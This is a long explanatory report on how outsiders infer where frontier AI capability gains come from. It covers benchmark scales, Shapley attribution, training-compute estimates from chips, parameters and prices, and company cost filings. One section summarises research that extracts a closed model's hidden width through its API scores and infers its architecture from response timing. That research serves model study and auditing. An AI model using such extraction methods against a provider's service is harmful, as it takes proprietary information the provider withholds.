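# Inferring from outside where frontier AI capability gains come from

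## What a capability gain is made of, and why the split is not unique

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable when it comes out. Each generation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has tended to beat the one before on tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Several things usually change at once between generations. The developer may use more computing power for training, better data or better methods, and the finished model may use far more computation on each answer. Companies rarely say how much each of these changed, so outsiders infer it from chip counts, prices, spending, leaks, test results and models that anyone can download. Forecasters use these estimates to predict AI progress. The estimates also matter legally, because some rules apply to models based on the computing power used to train them.

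Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Even someone with all of a company's internal records would have to decide what "how much of the gain came from X" means, and different reasonable meanings give very different numbers.

### How developers build and run a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error on text outside the training set, so lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

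Post-training covers all the training after that. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did. Sometimes people judge the answers, and sometimes a program does, for instance by checking that code passes its tests. A researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in a METR note (2026) that anything a computer can grade can also become training material, so an automatically graded test easily overstates what a model can do in ordinary work.

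Inference is the stage after training, when people use the model. The model produces text one token at a time, and each token requires computation. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, so one reply can use many times as much inference compute as another, and the developer or the user can often choose the amount.

Both training stages use data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes public datasets, web crawls, records of how people use the developer's own products, licensed material, work by paid contributors, and synthetic data generated by other models. Training on synthetic data from a stronger model is called distillation. RL instead needs tasks and a way to grade attempts at them. The model generates its own attempts and learns from them.

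"Training compute", counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), normally means the computing power used in the final training run, which produces the model that goes on sale. The experiments and failed attempts before that run use computing power too. Wan and colleagues score companies separately on whether they disclose the compute for the final run and for this earlier work.

### What companies publish and what they withhold

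OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard historical example of a lab withholding technical details. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual neural-network design for language, pretrained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then trained with RL from human feedback. It gave "no further details" about the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the dataset or the training method, citing competition and safety.

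Companies have since disclosed less, by at least one measure. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects, while most companies did publish evaluations of their models' capabilities. IBM scored 95, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies between the two editions. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence of a decline, because it disclosed its training compute in 2024, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but not in 2025. Companies that release their model parameters can also score low on openness, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did, with an average of only 30.

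Inside access helps less than one might hope. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure what to make of it.

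### Two scales for measuring a gain

Outsiders can see test results more clearly than other evidence, so most attempts to divide up a gain start from them. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) measures progress poorly over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The two most widely used scales avoid this problem in different ways.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one number per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

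score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73%, and two units above, 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, because other models took tests in common with each of them.

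Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Reducing capability to one number loses information. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. A high index also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

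METR's scale is the time horizon, and it uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, against task length, t:

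log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t).

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). It describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works, which is usually far less time than a person would need.

GPT-4's horizon was measured at about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the METR researcher quoted 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds later in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The long-run trend is more reliable than any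 single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted individual horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

The two scales can divide the same gain differently, and so can two readings of one scale. Suppose one improvement raises a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and a later one raises it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The later improvement accounts for 91% of the gain in minutes (270 of 297) but only half the gain in doublings, since both multiplied the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt the even split too. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks between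 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much the easier of the two. On their account, the later improvement deserves most of the credit because it was the harder step, regardless of how many minutes it added.

### Spending, the next unit, and what would be lost

People who ask how much RL or data "contributed" may be asking what the developer spent on it, what one more unit of it would add now, or what the model would lose without it. The answers can differ widely. Salt, for example, is a tiny part of the cost of a loaf of bread, and doubling it makes the bread worse, but bread without it is poor.

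*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Arguments of this kind rest on the cost of the next increase in RL, which depends on how much RL already uses. If RL uses 1% of a company's training compute, ten times as much RL raises the total bill by 9%. If RL already uses half, ten times as much RL multiplies the bill by 5.5. Even if each tenfold increase still brings the same improvement, the company can no longer afford them as often. RL can therefore have contributed a lot to recent gains while taking a small share of spending, and a growing share can be a sign that the cheap gains are running out.

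An ablation measures what the model would lose without one component by removing it and keeping the rest fixed. Ablations give the cleanest evidence about causes, but the losses from removing each component separately need not add up to the gain.

### A toy model with two ingredients

Suppose a hypothetical base model solves 20% of the tasks on a benchmark. The developer can train it with RL, let it reason at length before answering, or do both.

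| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 20 | 25 |
| With RL | 30 | 70 |

Either ingredient alone adds little, but together they add 50 points. A plausible explanation is that a base model writing at length may just wander, while RL can teach it to check its work and drop a bad approach, which helps only if it has room to do so.

How the 50 points are divided depends on which change is added first. If RL is added first, it raises the score from 20 to 30, which leaves 40 points for long reasoning. If long reasoning is added first, it raises the score from 20 to 25, and RL then adds the other 45 points.

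| Order of counting | Credit to RL | Credit to long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RL first | 10 | 40 |
| Long reasoning first | 45 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 27.5 | 22.5 |

Both orders use the same four numbers, and the arithmetic is correct in each. Removing RL from the finished model loses 45 points and removing long reasoning loses 40, a total of 85 from a gain of only 50. Adding each ingredient alone to the base model gains a total of only 15. The totals differ because 35 of the 50 points appear only when both ingredients are present, and there is no better reason to credit those points to one than to the other.

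The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out what a group of players wins together. For any number of components, a component's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the components could be added. In the toy case, each ingredient gets the points it adds alone plus half of the joint 35 points. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one to meet a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get equal shares. These conditions are sensible for dividing money among people with claims on it, but RL has no such claim. Splitting the joint points evenly is a bookkeeping convention that no experiment on the model could show to be right or wrong.

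The order in which a model is built does not settle how to split the gain. Developers run RL before anyone uses the model at length, which might suggest crediting RL with 10 points and long reasoning with 40. But the developer could have let the base model reason at length, and it would have scored 25. The purpose of the question is a better guide. A regulator who worries that a released model will grow more capable as users pay for longer reasoning needs only the 40 points that long reasoning adds after RL. A developer deciding whether to skip RL needs only the 45 points that RL adds when the model reasons at length.

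The Shapley value also depends on which components count as players. If we add pretraining and assume that every version without it scores zero, the 70 points divide into about 39 for pretraining, 17 for RL and 14 for long reasoning. RL's credit drops from 27.5 to under 17, although the model has not changed.

Whether two ingredients interact at all can depend on the scale used to measure capability. Imagine that RL adds 10 points of ECI and long reasoning adds 5, whatever else is present. On that scale, RL gets two-thirds of the gain regardless of order. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, and Ho and colleagues had also found that the horizon grew exponentially with their capability score. A model that starts at one hour would then reach 4 hours with RL alone, 2 hours with long reasoning alone and 8 hours with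 both. Together they add 7 hours, more than the 3 and 1 they add separately, so they reinforce each other when capability is measured in hours but not in ECI points. RL accounts for 3 of those 7 hours if it is added first and 6 if it is added last, so its share ranges from 43% to 86%.

Outsiders rarely have every cell of such a table. Developers sell the version that scores 70. Turning down a reasoning model's effort only roughly reproduces the 30, since a model trained to reason at length may do worse at short answers than one trained for them. The cells without RL require the base model, which companies with closed models usually don't release. More ingredients mean more missing cells, since four components that can each be present or absent make 16 versions, and each different combination of pretraining, data and RL would need its own training run.

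## Estimating training compute from hardware, model size and prices

The number of operations in a training run is a definite quantity once people agree on which operations count, unlike the credit RL deserves for a gain, which depends on how one asks the question. The company can work out the number from its records. Outsiders can try to estimate it, either from the number of chips and how long they ran or from the arithmetic that a model of a given size must do on a given amount of text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's public database of AI models, describes both methods.

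### Counting chips and counting arithmetic

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs. One of its examples is the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, which OpenAI said took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30% utilisation the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI did not give the number format, so 16-bit is an assumption based on the company and the year.

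OpenAI published none of these inputs for GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the two ends are:

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

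The middle is about 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch's low and high figures for chips and days are 10th and 90th percentiles, so if the errors in the two inputs are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that both are at or below their low ends. The uncertainty from chips and days is therefore somewhat narrower than the range. But the estimate assumes 30% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, and 50% would raise both ends by two-thirds.

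The model-size method needs less information:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six is roughly the number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. To predict the token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token.

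DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 670 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active. DeepSeek pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure 18 times too high.

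Epoch prefers to count arithmetic operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. Leaks about GPT-4 have let outsiders try both methods. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Other reports that the run used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months at 33% utilisation also give about 2 × 10²⁵. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because someone could have worked out the 33% from the other figures.

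### What outsiders can see of the hardware

Epoch AI estimated the chip count for GPT-4.5 by combining satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, with another group's estimate. Chips are not visible in satellite images, so analysts use the buildings and cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. Epoch's guide gives a formula for converting power to chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, the rest of its server raises that by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other losses add 8%. That makes about 1,400 watts per chip, so a site with 100 megawatts could run around 73,000 H100s.

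Companies sometimes disclose their total power. Epoch AI used OpenAI's figures, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converted these into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Chip deliveries are another source. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Shipments are good evidence for the total, but assigning chips to a developer takes more work because some developers mostly rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*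 (2026) therefore estimates the computing power each developer uses, whoever owns the chips.

The number of chips a developer has limits the size of any one training run, and in 2025 that limit was low enough to be informative. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which GPT-5 would have needed to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, would take at least 200,000 of them. By the hardware formula, 200,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would need more than six months for such a run. OpenAI also needed chips for users and experiments, and he said that tying up so many would be "pretty irresponsible".

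The same reasoning rules out much less now. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half of the fleet could do 2 × 10²⁷. Both are possible, and we can't choose between them from the size of the fleet.

Running time is harder to observe. Epoch AI says only that GPT-4.5's training "likely" ran from May to September 2024. Outsiders can't assume a standard length either, because Epoch found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That analysis covered the largest language models released after 2020, and only 38 had an estimated duration.

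### Sizing a closed model from its answers

The model-size method requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and developers of closed models rarely publish either. The token count is harder to estimate, so analysts usually assume that the developer chose the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest pretraining loss for the compute used. If that ratio is the same for small and large models, training compute grows with the square of the active parameter count, so overestimating the parameters by a factor of two overestimates compute by a factor of four.

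*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how to find a model's width through the programming interface (API) that its developer sells access to. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The width, or hidden dimension, is the length of that list, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. A model with a width of 4,000 may put out 100,000 scores, but those scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 4,000 sets of scores can count the independent ones to find the width. The attack needs an API that returns the scores, or enough information to reconstruct them.

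*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for APIs that reveal less. The researchers tested it on 32 open models, whose real dimensions are known, and their width estimates were off by 23% on average. They estimated depth, the number of layers, partly from how long a model took to produce its first token. For models with more than three billion parameters, they recovered depth and total size to within 53%. Timing also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so the error could well be larger for a commercial service.

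Others estimate size from what a model knows. Facts that can't be deduced have to be stored in the parameters, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, down to the subfields of little-cited computer scientists. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models of known size, which rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. For closed models, the line gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The 90% range for Fable 5 is 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

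Refusals can badly distort these estimates because a refusal is scored as a wrong answer. Without extended reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. The later models refused to answer far more often, so Li doesn't think Anthropic was shrinking its models.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it supplies the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, rather than from its recall of obscure facts. For all 19 dense models, which use every parameter on every token, the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. For mixtures of experts, the method gives only a lower bound, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

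The two methods also rank the models differently by size. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, more than Opus 4.6. Nikolić's unadjusted estimates are 122 billion for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Opus 4.6. At least one of these orderings is wrong, possibly because the two models differ so much in design that one of the tests doesn't measure size.

Even a perfect knowledge test would leave training compute uncertain. Li found that, among mixture-of-experts models, scores tracked the total number of parameters better than the active number, but the compute formula needs the active number. If Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters and uses one in eight of them on each token, it has about 440 billion active parameters. If it uses one in eighteen, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it has about 190 billion. With a fixed ratio of tokens to active parameters, that difference changes the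 estimated training compute by a factor of about five.

### What a fivefold price meant

Price and speed are useful evidence because they depend on active parameters. To write each token, the chips read the active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a model with more of them tends to be slower and more expensive to run. Analysts estimate a model's size by comparing its price and speed with those of models whose size they know. Anthropic had said nothing about the size of Fable 5, but Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, judged from its speed, its price and its answers to his questions about obscure facts that it might be the largest model from any company.

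In spring 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, five times the $5 and $25 it charged for its Opus models. Some observers concluded that Mythos was about five times as large as Opus. If so, and if the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, Mythos would have taken about 25 times as much compute to train.

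Within months, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at around half the price of the preview and twice that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model for general use. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are the same model, except that Fable 5 refuses some requests and gives weaker answers to others. By the same reasoning, a Mythos model was now only twice the size of Opus, which would imply two to four times the compute. Anthropic may have shrunk the model that much, but then the smaller version would also have had to set new records in software engineering and knowledge work. It seems more likely that much of the original fivefold price gap had nothing to do with size.

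The price fell again with Fable 5.2, which was also more capable than Fable 5.1. CloudZero, which helps businesses track their cloud bills, calculated that reading an 800,000-token set of contracts and writing a 20,000-token analysis would cost $9.00 with Fable 5.1 and $7.20 with Fable 5.2.

A model's price could be high at first for several reasons. Chips that can run a very large model efficiently may be scarce, and a developer with too few of them can use the price to limit demand. A developer can also take a larger profit margin on a model with no close competitor. It can charge more for faster output, which it gets by serving fewer users at once on each chip, at a higher cost per token.

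Earlier Opus models also suggest that price is a poor guide to size. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, then $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Li estimated that the two models have about 850 and 890 billion parameters, although the error band on each estimate is wide enough to hide a large difference. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which cost far more than the ordinary versions. In three of four generations, Li estimated that the Pro version was only 1.1 to 1.2 times the size of the ordinary one. The extra money mostly pays for longer reasoning.

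Li estimates that the price and speed method is uncertain by a factor of two or more, because hardware, batching and software all affect the result. The error may well be smaller for a ratio between two models that the same company runs on similar chips. The method is much less reliable for a new flagship on new chips, which is usually the model people most want to know about.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

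OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, though the better model, had probably used less training compute. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had applied a great deal of RL to a smaller base model, because RL for reasoning was then a much cheaper way to improve models.

The conclusion depends on how much RL OpenAI did, and outsiders have little evidence about that. The model-size formula doesn't fit RL well. The model first generates attempts, which takes two operations per active parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes about six. Nobody outside the company knows how many tokens the model generated or how many of them OpenAI discarded. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, it assumed that RL had used between 1% and 30% of the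 compute of the base model, which it presumed was GPT-4o or its smaller version. Its range for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose GPT-5 grew out of a base model of that size. Its total training compute would then depend on RL as follows.

| RL compute as a share of the base model's | Total from a base of 1 × 10²⁵ | Total from a base of 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
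| 30% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 300% | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Across the 1 to 30% range, GPT-5's estimated training compute stays below the low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. With the larger base, RL would need three times as much compute as pretraining to reach the middle of that estimate.

RL could conceivably have pushed GPT-5's training compute above GPT-4.5's. The estimate that RL used 1 to 30% as much compute as pretraining describes models from late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 11 months between the first o-series model and GPT-5, so even a starting share of 1% would have ended above 500%. If GPT-5 started from the larger base model, its total compute would then have exceeded the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.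 Epoch argues that OpenAI could not have scaled RL that far in the time it had, because it would have run short of good training tasks and of computing power for experiments. This is plausible, but it rests on expected bottlenecks, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured the RL share.

The comparison also depends on which compute figure one uses for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the whole hardware range. Epoch inferred this figure from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also depend on how efficient the comparison models are,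 because a more efficient model scores like a larger one. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a GPT-5 with the larger base and 30% RL would match it in training compute.

The hardware figure is probably the better one. When Epoch estimated OpenAI's spending, it based its GPT-4.5 figure on chips and days of training because it had more evidence about those than about the number of operations. *Pre-training isn't dead* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the middle of the hardware range.

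Epoch's claim covers only the final training run, and the group thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch also points out that if a larger model wrote some of a smaller model's training text, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

### The models of 2026

Compute estimates for particular models have become scarce as models have become more capable. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models she and her colleagues at Our World in Data wanted to chart have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Existing estimates can be off by a factor of 30, which matches the widest of Epoch's three confidence levels. These levels allow for errors of 3, 10 and 31 times in either direction.

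Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP goes up only to mid-2025. Its largest figure is 4.6 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok-3. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and labels the figure speculative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used 1 to 4 × 10²⁵, and Opus 4 is larger and may be on the scale of GPT-4.5, so Epoch put Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

For newer Claude models, the most detailed figures come from individuals. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, first guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That follows from the model-size formula with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, he revised his guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He now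 assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of his first estimate.

Nesov had found that his first guess fit Anthropic's prices and profit margins. The smaller model fits them too if Anthropic's chips run it at about 40% of their peak speed, rather than the 60 to 70% he had assumed. He also now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, not 8-bit as he had assumed. Chips of that generation can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit, so the same chips running for the same time would give half the FLOP count in 16-bit. He suggests about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 16-bit for Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run, for which he had earlier guessed 6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit.

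## Costs, company filings and leaks

Nesov tested his guesses about Claude against Anthropic's prices and profit margins. Financial figures are useful evidence because a company that keeps its operation counts secret usually still has to tell investors what it spends. But "training cost" can mean the rent on the chips during the final run, that run plus the experiments before it, a total that includes researchers' pay, or the price of buying the hardware. These figures can differ more than a hundredfold for the same model and all be accurate.

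### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It trained V3 for a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 96% of the chip-hours, and post-training took only about 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out its earlier research and its experiments on design, methods and data.

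The number is believable for what it covers. Pretraining V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip must have averaged about a fifth of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% of peak when they estimate the cost of Chinese companies' pretraining runs on the same chip. They also assume rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, at which V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

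In January 2025 many investors compared DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending in total, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. That month SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

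In September 2025, DeepSeek published a much smaller figure in a *Nature* paper. It put the cost of R1, the reasoning model it made by applying RL to V3's base model, at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 per hour. The figure covers the RL and the preparation of some fine-tuning data, but not the cost of V3 itself or the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

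| What the figure covers | Cost | Multiple of the V3 figure |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training on top of V3 | $0.294 million | 0.05 |
| Chip rent for V3's final run | $5.6 million | 1 |
| Both of these together | $5.9 million | 1.05 |
| Buying 2,048 H800s, at an illustrative $30,000 each | $61 million | 11 |
| All of DeepSeek's servers, as SemiAnalysis estimated | $1.6 billion | 287 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 5,000, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who already had DeepSeek's recipe could repeat V3 with about $6 million of rented chips, while building a lab like DeepSeek would cost something closer to the last row. Only part of the $1.6 billion belongs to V3, though, because the same servers also ran experiments, served users and trained later models.

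The two DeepSeek figures together also let outsiders see directly how much compute a company used for RL, which is rare. R1's extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's, within the 1 to 30% range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's first reasoning models. The share in FLOP was probably lower, since chips tend to sit idle more during RL.

None of the rows includes pay. DeepSeek hasn't published its wage bill in these papers, but two other Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish theirs when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development (R&D) compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first six months. On these ratios, staff would add a third or more to the compute bill, although the figures include employees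 who don't build models.

### Final runs and the rest of the research budget

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on the final training runs of their released models with their total spending on R&D compute. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models the companies never released.

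| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Where the R&D figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Press reports of documents shown to investors |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Hong Kong stock-market filing |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Hong Kong stock-market filing |

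The OpenAI figure depends most on reporting. *The Information* and *The New York Times* described documents from September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. The guess has little effect on the final-run share, which would fall to about 8% with three years and rise to 12% with one.

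The cost of GPT-4.5 matters much more. Epoch AI estimated it from ranges for the number of chips, the days of training and the rent per chip, which it put at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run cost $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three are at the high end. The middle is about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. At the high end, GPT-4.5 alone would have taken 24% of the R&D budget, but all three inputs are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

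For the two Chinese companies, the filings give the total, and Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs by converting FLOP estimates into dollars. The final runs' share of MiniMax's total depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is a little too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from outside suppliers, so counting any research on its own machines would lower its share.

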